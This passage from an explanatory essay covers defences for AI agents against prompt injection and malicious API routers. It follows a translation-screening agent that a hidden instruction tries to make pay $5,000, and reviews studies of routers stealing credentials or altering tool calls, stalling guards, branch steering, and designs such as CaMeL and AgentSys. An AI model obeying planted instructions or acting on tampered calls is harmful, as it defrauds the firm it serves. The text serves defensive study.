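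They also report that the sanitiser never flagged harmless content. But they examined nine tasks that the agent completed less often with the sanitiser, and blamed two of the failures on the sanitiser removing information the agent needed. A firm might not notice such an error, because the agent would compare the contract with a translation that was missing a clause.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that the benchmarks are too easy and partly broken, so the near-perfect scores don't prove that the problem is solved. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection overwrites information that the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. Other tasks count as failures if the agent sends an extra message, even if it also sends the right one. Fixing these problems raised the share of tasks that an undefended agent completed under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

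Agent Security Bench had a worse flaw. It added the attacker's tools to those the agent had selected for each step, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the success rate against an undefended agent fell from 73.6% to 9.25%, so most of the measured success had come from the test's design. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent can still do its job, so a filter that deleted everything would get a perfect score.

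Their main criticism is that the attacks are too weak, which Kurakin and colleagues also say of older benchmarks. Detectors and sanitisers do much worse against attackers who adapt, as *NetInjectBench* (2026) also notes. In a harder test by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the attackers' success rate against the sanitiser rose from 0% to 30%.

More recent systems combine several detectors with fixed rules. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues at Oracle AI, 2026) uses one detector for the user's messages, another for tool results and a third to judge whether the user's request supports an action that changes something. Ordinary code also checks which agents may send messages to each other and in what format. On six benchmarks, with three recent models as agents, the system reduced the overall attack success rate by 71.5% to 86.3% without a significant loss of usefulness on harmless tasks. Roughly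 one in seven to more than one in four of the attacks that would have worked on an unguarded agent still succeeded.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if malicious deliverables are rare. Suppose that a screening agent receives 1,000 deliverables, of which 10 are malicious, and that its detector catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 2.3% of the others. The 95% and the number of malicious files are assumptions. The 2.3% is the rate that Paul and Nandy reported for the detector in their sanitiser. On average, the detector will then flag

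- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 malicious deliverables, and
- 990 × 0.023 ≈ 22.8 harmless ones.

That makes about 32 alarms, of which only 29% are real. The detector also misses 0.5 malicious deliverables on average, or one in twenty.

In general, if *p* is the share of deliverables that are malicious, *s* the share of those the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless ones it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This share depends heavily on *p*. If one deliverable in 1,000 is malicious, about 4% of alarms are real, but if one in ten is malicious, 82% are. To judge how much to trust an alarm, a firm therefore needs an estimate of how often its suppliers cheat as well as the detector's advertised accuracy.

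The detector is still useful in this example. It lowers the share of malicious deliverables from one in 100 to about one in 1,900 among the 968 or so that pass. But it also flags the work of 23 honest suppliers, who lose their pay if the screening agent rejects flagged work automatically. If a person instead reviews each alarm for ten minutes, the review takes more than five hours, most of it spent on honest work. A reviewer who has just cleared seven false alarms may also give the eighth alarm less attention.

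Adding detectors doesn't necessarily help. *MAS-Guard* uses the strictest verdict when guards disagree. If three detectors checked every deliverable under that rule, each with a 2.3% false-positive rate and independent errors, they would wrongly flag 1 − 0.977³ = 6.7% of harmless deliverables, or about 67 in every 1,000 instead of 23. They would also catch more attacks, but perhaps not many more if all three had learned from the same examples.

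The calculation also assumes that every malicious file has the same 95% chance of being caught. The detector may instead catch some kinds of attack every time and always miss others. A translator who finds a kind it misses can keep using it with almost no chance of being caught. The one-in-twenty figure applies to a mixed batch of attacks from many people, not to one attacker who keeps trying.

### Pass or block when time runs out

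A screening agent may also fail to reach any verdict because the file is too long, a service is down, or an attacker has deliberately stalled it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that content can exhaust a guard that reasons before it decides. The operator can limit the guard's time or computation, but must then decide whether the system passes the deliverable (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed) when the guard reaches that limit.

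Failing open makes the check easy to get around, because an attacker only has to delay the screening agent, not fool it. Failing closed lets him stop the work instead. If the firm needs the contract by Friday and the screening agent is stuck on his file, honest translators may also lose the job.

Whether to block or pass a deliverable that has timed out depends on the stakes. Let *q* be the probability that it is malicious, *L* the expected loss from passing a malicious one, and *D* the cost of blocking an honest one. Blocking is cheaper when *qL* > (1 − *q*)*D*. With *L* = $5,000 and *D* = $100, blocking is cheaper once *q* exceeds about 2%.

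In the batch of 1,000, only 1% of the deliverables are malicious, but the share among those that time out, *q*, can be much higher because they aren't a random sample. If two of the 10 malicious files time out, along with 1% of the 990 honest ones, *q* is 2 / (2 + 9.9), or about 17%, which weakens the case for passing deliverables that time out. If attackers learn that the system fails open, more of them will try to cause timeouts, which raises *q* further.

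Payments and other actions that are hard to undo should therefore normally fail closed. The firm can still allow harmless steps, such as an employee opening the translation in an isolated viewer, as long as the file is clearly marked as unchecked. Payment terms can also make a system fail open by accident. If escrow pays the translator after three days unless the screening agent objects, the translator gets paid even if the agent is still stuck and hasn't finished checking the work.

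Failing closed does less damage if the time limit applies to each file separately. The screening agent can then set aside a file that times out and go on to the next, so one translator can't hold up the others. It should also record a timeout as undecided, not as a rejection, because an honest translator may have sent a long document.

The firm can also leave the undecided cases to a person. Kachuee and colleagues let a guard pass or block an action, send the agent feedback so that the agent can correct itself, or pause until the user approves the action. Pausing suits a $5,000 payment that happens once a month. It works less well if a translator can trigger a hundred approval requests in an afternoon, because the person answering them also has limited time.

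## What if the intermediary's own software or operator is the attacker?

An attacker who controls the machine between the screening agent and its model can change the model's verdict before the agent acts on it, even if the model read the translator's file, ignored the hidden line and judged it accurately. Training a model to resist planted instructions doesn't protect against this, because the attacker alters the text after the model has written it.

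### How a router comes to read everything

Many agents reach their model through an API router, which may relay their traffic to several providers. An API router is different from a screening agent that routes tasks to other agents. Developers like API routers because they can use many models through one address, with one key and one bill. Some routers also charge less than the provider or work in countries that the provider doesn't serve.

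Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe the path of a request. For the contract, it would look like this:

1. The screening agent opens an encrypted connection to the router and sends its request, which includes the firm's instructions, the contract, the translation and any emails it has read for the job.
2. The encryption ends at the router, which decrypts the request, checks the agent's key and picks an account with a provider.
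3. The router opens a second encrypted connection and forwards the request to the provider.
4. The provider's model writes a tool call that pays the translator $200, and the provider sends it back.
5. The router decrypts the reply and passes it on. The agent's software checks the format of the call and runs it.

At the second step, a dishonest router can copy any password in the request. At the fifth, it can change $200 to $5,000 and insert another account number. It doesn't have to break the encryption or intrude on the connection, because the firm chose the router and each connection protects the text only as far as the router. Nothing in the reply proves that the model wrote it.

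### Tests of 428 routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, measured how often routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and from shops hosted by Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public online communities. They checked the returned tool calls for malicious code, and they planted credentials that an honest router has no reason to use, to see whether anyone would steal them. These were keys to Amazon's cloud service and the private key to a wallet holding some ether, a cryptocurrency.

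Nine routers (2.1% of the sample) injected malicious code, one of them paid and eight free. Two of them attacked only after some condition was met. Seventeen routers used the planted Amazon keys, and one emptied the wallet. The wallet held less than $50, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog article about the study.

An honest router can also expose its customers if it buys its own access from a less trustworthy supplier. To study this, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. They also set up poorly secured decoy routers, which attracted about 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, according to VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data*. About 2 billion tokens passed through the decoys, along with 99 credentials from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's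 coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval, so whoever controlled the decoys could have run commands on those users' machines.

The sample came from marketplaces and free lists, so it can't show how large commercial services such as OpenRouter behave. Testing may also have missed malicious routers in the sample, because a router that attacks only after a particular keyword or the thousandth request will behave normally in a short test.

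Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 services that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, had public prices, and accepted cards or PayPal. They screened 3,332 responses to requests about code and software setup and confirmed no injections. This is consistent with the earlier result, because if 2.1% of all routers injected code, a random sample of 20 would contain no such router about 65% of the time (0.979²⁰). The requests also carried no credentials and never led to a tool running, so they may not have triggered an attack that requires either.

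Wu and colleagues did find four routers that returned tool calls that the request had forbidden, at least in the first of two rounds of testing. An operator who turns off tools while the model reads the translator's file therefore can't rely on the router to keep them off, so his own software has to refuse any call that arrives. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for the same request. They may have inflated the count or added hidden instructions to the request, and the test couldn't distinguish the two.

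Seven of the ten cheap routers also differed in accuracy from the official model, as did two of the ten others. The difference between the price groups could be chance (*p* = 0.07), and a fifth of the results changed when Wu and colleagues repeated the test. The accuracy may differ because some routers substitute a cheaper model. That would be a security problem for a screening agent, even if the router's operator only wanted to save money. A firm might choose Opus 5 for its resistance to prompt injection and unknowingly get a model that the translator can easily hijack.

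### One changed line

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, built a malicious router to test whether users would notice it tampering with a model's replies. The router changes one field of a reply, such as an argument in a tool call. It can then send the altered reply back to the same model, which rewrites the surrounding explanation to match.

In one test, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The model's code used a function that neutralises dangerous text before a page displays it. The router replaced this function with one that marks the text as safe, so an attacker could run scripts in visitors' browsers. All the tests passed, and Claude Code reported that the fix was verified.

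On a larger set of programming problems, 62.4% of solutions passed the public tests when the router tampered with them, compared with 65.4% without tampering. Of the tampered solutions that passed, 99.7% contained the planted weakness. In 60 runs on Django bugs, the tampering defeated a hidden security test 69.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% for honest runs. Only 51.7% of the tampered patches passed the public tests, so the tampering can have defeated the security test while still passing the public tests in at most 51.7% of runs. This contradicts the introduction, where Luo and colleagues state that the public tests still passed in the full 69.0%.

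A screening agent's own router could alter its verdicts, and an honest third-party agent's router could corrupt that agent's code before delivery. If the screening agent checks the code only by running the public tests, it will probably approve the corrupted code, and the programmer who sent it won't know that anything is wrong.

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) with 400 malicious samples. In the crudest attacks, the router replaced the model's whole reply with a malicious tool call. In the subtlest, it had the model generate a new reply around the malicious call, word by word. Without additional defences, the agents stopped none of the attacks, because they had no way to tell whether a tool call came from the model or the router.

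### What the user can check alone

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that users can install without the provider's help. A policy gate blocks every tool call that its rules don't explicitly allow. Anomaly screening looks for unusual replies. An append-only log records each reply so that any later change can be detected.

According to Xie and colleagues, the tests showed that an attacker can evade all three defences. For example, if a gate checks only which website a software package comes from, the attacker can get past it by substituting a malicious package with almost the same name from the same website. The defences also examine only what the router sends back, so they can't protect a password that the router has already read in the request.

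Fu and colleagues found that a list of permitted actions and a language model reviewing the replies both helped, but neither was enough. Luo and colleagues tested detectors with the threshold set to flag 5% of honest replies. The best detector caught 30% of the altered solutions to programming problems and 9% of the altered Django patches. The altered code was valid and plausible, and the detectors had no other basis for judging it.

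Defences designed for prompt injection can fail here too. CaMeL, one such defence, has the model write its plan as code and then runs that code. It held the router's success rate to 14.5%, but the rate rose to 50.1% when Luo and colleagues had the router put its own action in the first line of the code. CaMeL also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed from 87.2% to 37.9%.

A policy gate should work better for payments than for code. If it allows only a $200 payment to the chosen translator, it will block the $5,000 transfer, whoever wrote the call.

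### Replies that the provider signs

The detectors failed because they had to guess from the content whether someone had altered it. Luo and colleagues propose that the provider sign its replies instead. Email providers already do something similar so that recipients can check whether anyone changed a message on the way.

In their scheme, called sign-c, a component on the provider's side signs a short record of each exchange,

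*b* = (*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*))).

Here *s* and *t* identify the session and the turn, *q* is the request, and *c* is the model's tool calls together with its reason for stopping. The function κ puts each of them into a standard form, so that harmless changes in spacing or field order don't matter. H then reduces the result to a short fingerprint. A small program on the user's machine computes the same record from the request it sent and the tool calls it received, and lets the agent act only if the record and the signature match.

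The router can't forge the signature without the provider's private key. It can't remove the signature either, because the user's program requires one on every reply from this provider. The program must get this rule and the key for checking signatures through a channel the router doesn't control. The router can then only withhold the reply, which the user will notice.

In the tests, the scheme blocked every altered reply and rejected none of the 694 honest ones. It added about 3 milliseconds to replies that typically took 18 seconds. But Luo and colleagues ran the signing component themselves. The scheme works only if providers adopt it, and Liu and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no provider enforced such protection.

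The signature also doesn't cover ordinary prose. If the model writes "reject this translation" as plain text, a router can still turn it into an approval. The operator can avoid this by having the model give its verdict through a tool call, which the signature does cover. But a signature doesn't show that the verdict is right. If the translator's file hijacks the model, the provider will sign the $5,000 payment as the model's genuine output.

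Xie and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't need the provider. They move the part of the router that handles decrypted text into an enclave, a sealed area of the processor that even the machine's owner can't read or modify. Before the user's machine sends anything, it checks a fingerprint of the code running inside the enclave. The router then passes on requests and replies unchanged. The design adds about 6 milliseconds per request and blocked all the attacks Liu and colleagues described.

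The fingerprint proves which code is running, but someone still has to verify that the code isn't malicious. To make this easier, the trusted part is only 851 lines long. When Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in the code, one of two coding agents found all ten and the other found eight. The router's operator must also agree to use the enclave, and a dishonest operator has no reason to agree unless customers insist.

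### An honest gateway with a poisoned update

An attacker can also compromise a router without its operator's knowledge. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source program that lets developers run their own router. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python software.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the LiteLLM team used to check its own software. Attackers had compromised Trivy and reportedly used stolen credentials to access LiteLLM's publishing system. Coopersmith (2026) had already linked the attack to Trivy that day in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, a post to a security mailing list. The attacker uploaded the files directly to PyPI without changing the public source code, so a customer who reviewed that code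 would have found nothing wrong.

The malicious versions searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, encrypted what they found, and sent it to an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. According to the security firm Integrity360, the code in version 1.82.8 ran whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. Trend Micro reports that users discovered the attack because a bug made the malware copy itself endlessly and crash their machines. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

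LiteLLM says the files were available for about 40 minutes, but *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an NHS cyber alert, states that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the upload. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check for the malicious versions, and that later time is the safer cutoff.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies, meaning that it used fixed versions of other software instead of automatically fetching the latest ones. A user can also verify a download by comparing its fingerprint with a published one. LiteLLM has since released fingerprints for its earlier versions and begun signing its images.

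Pinning stops a sudden malicious update, but it can't help if the pinned version was already malicious, and it delays security fixes as well as attacks. A signature doesn't help if an attacker controls the system that builds and signs the software, because he can get a valid signature for his own version. A customer who rents a router can't pin the software on the operator's server.

### Keys and records kept elsewhere

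The malicious routers took credentials from the traffic, and the LiteLLM malware took them from the machine it ran on. The firm can guard against both by keeping the wallet's key in a separate payment service on another machine. The screening agent would send this service only an amount and a recipient, so the key would never appear in a request to the model.

But the router would still see the contract and the emails. It could also steal money without the key by changing the amount and recipient in the tool call, and the payment service would then make the altered payment. So the firm also needs narrow limits on what the service will pay.

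An append-only log held by another party can show afterwards what happened. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so altering an old entry creates a detectable mismatch. If only the firm keeps a log, that log contains only the replies the router delivered, and proving tampering requires comparing them with the provider's record of what it sent. Even then, the firm may not learn about the $5,000 until after the money is gone.

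Logs are more useful when the firm rents its screening agent and the operator takes a commission from one of the translators. The operator can add a line favouring that translator to the agent's standing instructions, without tampering with any reply. The provider will correctly sign the biased verdict, and the $200 payment to the chosen translator will pass every limit on the wallet.

If an outside party holds a log of all the bids, deliverables and verdicts, the firm can have a different agent rejudge the old jobs and see whether the same translator keeps winning. The operator could defeat this check by dropping rival bids before they reach the log, so the translators should submit their bids to the log directly.

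## How can the part that reads be kept apart from the part that acts?

Signatures and logs protect a verdict after the model has written it, but the same model still reads the translator's file and chooses the next tool call. A designer can have a separate model with no tools read the file, so that the model making tool calls never sees it.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting reading and acting between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request, makes a plan and calls the tools. A quarantined model processes untrusted content and has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker may take it over at any time. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between the two models and runs the tool calls.

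The privileged model has to plan around text it can't see. The controller therefore stores each piece of untrusted text under a name, such as $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name. The translation job would run like this:

1. The controller passes the firm's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the translator's file. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
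3. The privileged model asks for a comparison of $VAR1 with the contract. The controller puts the real text into that request and sends it to the quarantined model.
4. The quarantined model writes its findings, and the controller stores them as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the firm.

The line about $5,000 reaches the quarantined model at the third step and may well take it over. But that model can only write text, and the text goes into $VAR2, which the privileged model never reads.

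Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes all the protection. An employee can also undo it by pasting part of the translator's covering email into the request, because the privileged model then treats that text as the firm's own words. The findings in $VAR2 may also contain a false story about a notary's deposit, and the employee might believe it.

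The design also has a gap that Willison hadn't noticed. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with an example from Google DeepMind researchers. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model has the quarantined model find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the controller sends the document there. The attack works even though the privileged model chose the right tool, because the attacker controlled the address passed to it. The translator could do the same if the firm's request was to pay whatever his invoice says.

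### The plan as a program

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind researchers' own system, closes this gap by checking where each value came from before a tool uses it (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of Python, before the system reads anything untrusted. A purpose-built interpreter then runs the program line by line.

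Suppose the firm asks its agent to check the file from translator A and, if the translation is good, to email it to the lawyer and pay the agreed $200. The program might be:

```
contract = read_file("contract.pdf")
delivery = fetch_delivery("translator_a")
account  = lookup_supplier("translator_a")

verdict = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Is [delivery] an accurate translation of [contract]?",
    output_schema=PassOrFail,
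)

if verdict == "pass":
    send_email(to="lawyer", attachment=delivery)
    pay(recipient=account, amount=200)
else:
    tell_user("The translation did not pass the check.")
```

The first three lines fetch the contract, the translator's file and, from the firm's own records, his account number. The interpreter stores all three as variables. None of them reaches the privileged model, which has already finished its work.

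The hidden instruction can influence the quarantined model when it reads `delivery`. The model may then try to send $5,000, but it has no payment tool, and the interpreter accepts only "pass" or "fail" as its answer. If the model writes "pay $5,000 to this account", the interpreter rejects the answer. The program has no line that pays $5,000, and the file's contents cannot add one.

The interpreter also attaches tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, to every variable. They record where the data came from and who may read it, and a value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy for that tool. The firm's policy for `pay` might require that the recipient and the amount come from the firm's request or its records. Both do here, so the interpreter allows the payment.

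Now suppose that the program took the amount from the invoice:

```
amount = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the amount due in [delivery]",
    output_schema=Number,
)
pay(recipient=account, amount=amount)
```

The hidden instruction can make the quarantined model return 5,000, which is a valid number. But `amount` has inherited the tag of `delivery`, so the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the firm to approve it. Policies can protect data in the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe, for example, a rule against emailing private data to anyone without the right to read it.

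Someone has to write and update these policies, and if they require approval too often, people learn to click "yes" out of habit. Debenedetti and colleagues concede both points and don't claim to have solved prompt injection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three further gaps. CaMeL trusts the user's initial prompt, leaves room for an attacker to manipulate the output, and is exposed to side channels, such as a program's running time, from which an outsider can infer something about hidden data.

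### What the separation costs

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, including a bank and an office. It has 629 task-and-attack combinations. Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL effectively solves the benchmark. Later tests by other researchers support the claim as far as security is concerned, but CaMeL completed far fewer tasks.

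Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, ran CaMeL and several other defences with GPT-4o-mini, and compared them with their own system, AgentSys.

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.7% | 63.5% | 48.3% | 0.82 million |
| CaMeL | 0% | 30.0% | 33.4% | 6.09 million |
| AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% | 52.9% | 3.25 million |

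*SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL separately and got almost the same result. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In both tests, CaMeL stopped every attack but failed about 70% of ordinary tasks.

GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and CaMeL depends heavily on how well the privileged model can write a program for data it hasn't seen, so a current model would probably complete more tasks. How many extra tokens CaMeL needs is also uncertain. In the table, it used more than seven times as many as the undefended agent, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that it used only 2.8 times as many for the median task with GPT-4o.

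The policies matter as much as the separation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with the policy checks switched off and on. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent running on MiMo-v2.5. These attacks presumably changed the values that went into planned tool calls, because the separation already prevents unplanned ones. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. A firm that installs CaMeL without writing policies therefore gets much less protection than it might expect from the 0% result.

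### Workers that return only a form

AgentSys keeps more of an ordinary agent's flexibility because its main agent chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing the whole plan in advance. Before each call, the main agent specifies the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address, and the type of each. A short-lived worker agent then reads the tool's raw output and fills in the fields, so the main agent never sees the raw output.

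Separating the two parts helps partly because an injection no longer stays in the context window while the agent makes later decisions. Wen and colleagues found that in tasks with four tool calls, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection arrived with the first call, but only 15.4% when it arrived with the second.

A worker may call other tools to fill in its form, but a validator must approve any call that would change something. The validator is a language model that receives the user's request and the list of earlier calls, but none of the untrusted text. If it rejects the call, a sanitiser cleans the tool's output and the worker tries again. Attacks succeeded in 2.2% of cases with the separate workers alone and in 8.6% with the validator and sanitiser alone, so the separation provides most of the protection.

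The remaining weakness is the form, because a text field can hold an instruction. A worker asked for a name may return "Alice" followed by an order to the main agent. Wen and colleagues say the returned values are validated against the declared fields, but the main agent accepts any well-formed data object, so a worker can also add fields that nobody requested. In their tests, an attack that told the worker to add such fields raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 1.4%. An automated attacker that revised its text after each failure reached 2.1% overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks, which are the closest to the work of a screening agent with a wallet.

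That is still far below the undefended agent's 30.7%, and AgentSys completed more than twice as many tasks as CaMeL. AgentSys looks like the better choice for a job where a mistake does little harm. For the $10,000 wallet, I would not count on a text field staying harmless, since the translator can keep revising his file.

### Simpler patterns

CaMeL is the most elaborate of several designs that rest on the same principle. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees with current language models, so they describe six patterns for agents that do less. Four of these patterns suit a screening agent.

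| Pattern | How the translation job would work | What a hidden instruction can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it opens the file | The content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each bid and returns a short answer in a fixed format, and a second step combines the answers | The answer about the attacker's own bid |
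| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles the file only by its variable name | The text stored under that name |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The values that the program takes from the file, unless a policy blocks them |

The other two patterns are the action selector, which never sees the results of its actions, and context minimisation, which removes the user's prompt before the agent replies. Neither helps much when the job is to read a stranger's work and act on the result.

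Map-reduce is particularly useful for choosing among translators. If one model reads all three bids, a hidden line in one bid can make it misjudge the other two. With a separate model for each bid, the line affects only the bid that contains it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks for invoices among a user's files. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can then do no more than get a malicious file labeled as an invoice, which they could also have done by writing a real one.

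### Verdicts too short to carry an instruction

The map-reduce example works because a yes or no answer cannot contain an instruction. Willison's original proposal allows the same exception, letting the quarantined model's answer reach the privileged model if ordinary software has first checked that it belongs to a fixed set of categories.

The size of that set limits how much the attacker can transmit. If a reader can return *N* different outputs, each output carries at most log₂(*N*) bits of information. A reader that returns pass or fail together with a score from 1 to 5 has 2 × 5 = 10 possible outputs, so it transmits at most log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits per item. If the software works out pass or fail from the score, the reader needs only five outputs, which carry at most about 2.3 bits. A ten-digit account number takes about 33 bits, so the translator can't fit even the account number for his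 $5,000 into one verdict.

Adding a comment field lets much more information through. A comment of 200 characters, drawn from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, can carry up to 200 × log₂(95) ≈ 1,300 bits. That is plenty for the whole instruction, so if the privileged model reads the comment, the translator has the same problem as before.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested restricted outputs in three kinds of agent. The quarantined agent could return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false, and choices from a fixed list. Any list of these values also had a maximum length, because a long enough series of numbers can encode a sentence. A single number with no upper limit can encode one too, so a designer should also set a range.

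Their shopping agent is the closest to a screening agent. A quarantined model reads each product review and returns two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. That allows 121 possible outputs, or 6.9 bits per review. The privileged agent sees only the number of reviews and the median of each score, so one hostile review has little influence. In the calendar agent, the quarantined model turns emails into a list of fixed time slots. In the bug-fixing agent, it reads a bug report and returns the type of bug and the numbers of the suspicious files and lines.

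| Agent | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, restricted | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The restriction didn't reduce the number of completed tasks where a few numbers or dates contained all that the privileged agent needed. It reduced the number by a third in bug fixing, where the wording of the report matters. Checking a translation is probably more like the cases where numbers or dates were enough, as long as the firm only wants to know whether to pay.

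But an honest translator whose work fails will want to know why. The firm could let the reader choose from 20 types of error and give a page number from 1 to 40. The translator would then know where to look, and the reader would have only 800 possible answers, or about 9.6 bits. If the firm needs a full explanation, the controller can show the comment to an employee without passing it to the privileged model. The employee should then treat the comment as the translator's own words, because the translator may have dictated it.

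ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes a commercial system that uses restricted outputs for a similar decision, whether to approve employees' requests for access to software. Its quarantined agents usually turn the stated reason for a request into a choice from a fixed list. When that isn't enough, they write a summary, with anything that looks like a command removed. ConductorOne presents the barrier between its agents as structural, which is fair for the fixed choices, but the security of the summaries depends on a model detecting every command. The article gives no test results.

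Restricted verdicts can also slowly leak data. If the translator learns his score, he can hide an instruction in his translation to give a 5 if the firm's mailbox contains a certain name and a 4 otherwise. He would then learn one fact about the mailbox with each delivery. The firm can prevent this by giving the quarantined model only the contract and the translation, both of which he already has.

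### Choosing a branch

The translator can still get a false "pass". He can hide an instruction to approve the work, or just attach a forged proofreading certificate. Jacob and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception.

In the program above, a false "pass" makes the program send a bad translation to the lawyer and pay $200 for it. The attacker has chosen between two branches that the firm's own agent wrote, and he can't add a third. Without the separation, he could have tried to get everything in the wallet and the mailbox. But the number of bits he controls doesn't indicate the size of the loss, since a single bit is enough to approve a contract with a reversed liability clause.

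In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. A privileged model writes a plan in advance, and a quarantined model looks at the screen. Such plans usually include a step for closing cookie notices. When the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, the agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's website, even though every action it took was in the plan. They call this branch steering. They then tried cross-checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen, but both defences failed against at least some attacks.

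Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, built a benchmark of 101 tasks, in areas from bank transfers to warehouse logistics, and attacked three kinds of agent. Separating planning from reading hardly helped by itself on these tasks. The attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against an agent with that separation, compared with 94.4% against an ordinary agent.

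Their own system, COBRA, sets limits on each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. A branch may contact only certain websites, call only certain tools and pass only certain values to them. Software outside the models checks every web request and tool call against these limits. COBRA reduced the attack success rate to 0% and kept 97% of the completed tasks. It blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 harmless runs.

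The 0% leaves out some attacks that matter for a screening agent, because Zingrillo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits of the current branch. Paying the agreed $200 to the chosen translator for a bad translation, for example, breaks no limit, so it wouldn't count.

A screening agent can't fully achieve data-flow integrity, which Zingrillo and colleagues define to mean that untrusted data can't influence which branch the agent takes. Its verdict has to depend on the translator's file to be useful, and a policy that refused every payment based on untrusted data would refuse honest translators too. The firm therefore has to let the file influence the choice, and make sure that it could accept the result of each branch if an attacker picked it. A branch that pays $200 may be acceptable, but one that pays "whatever the translator says he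 is owed" isn't.

### When the next step depends on the text

A translation check has the same few steps every time, so a model can plan it without reading the translation. Separation causes the most difficulty when the next step depends on something the agent has to read first. Suppose the third-party agent delivers a computer program instead, with a file explaining how to install and test it. The privileged model can't plan the test without the explanation, but it mustn't read it because a stranger wrote it.

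One response is to plan for every case in advance. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. Their plans for operating a computer averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, because the planner had to allow for login pages, pop-ups and failed clicks that might never occur. Each extra branch makes the agent more useful but gives an attacker another branch to choose.

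Even with long plans, agents in COBRA completed fewer tasks than ordinary agents, which look at the screen before each step. Zingrillo and colleagues used the same model for both roles in COBRA and for the ordinary agent. With up to five attempts per task, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8% in COBRA. Kimi K2.5 completed 42.1% as an ordinary agent and 25.5% in COBRA.

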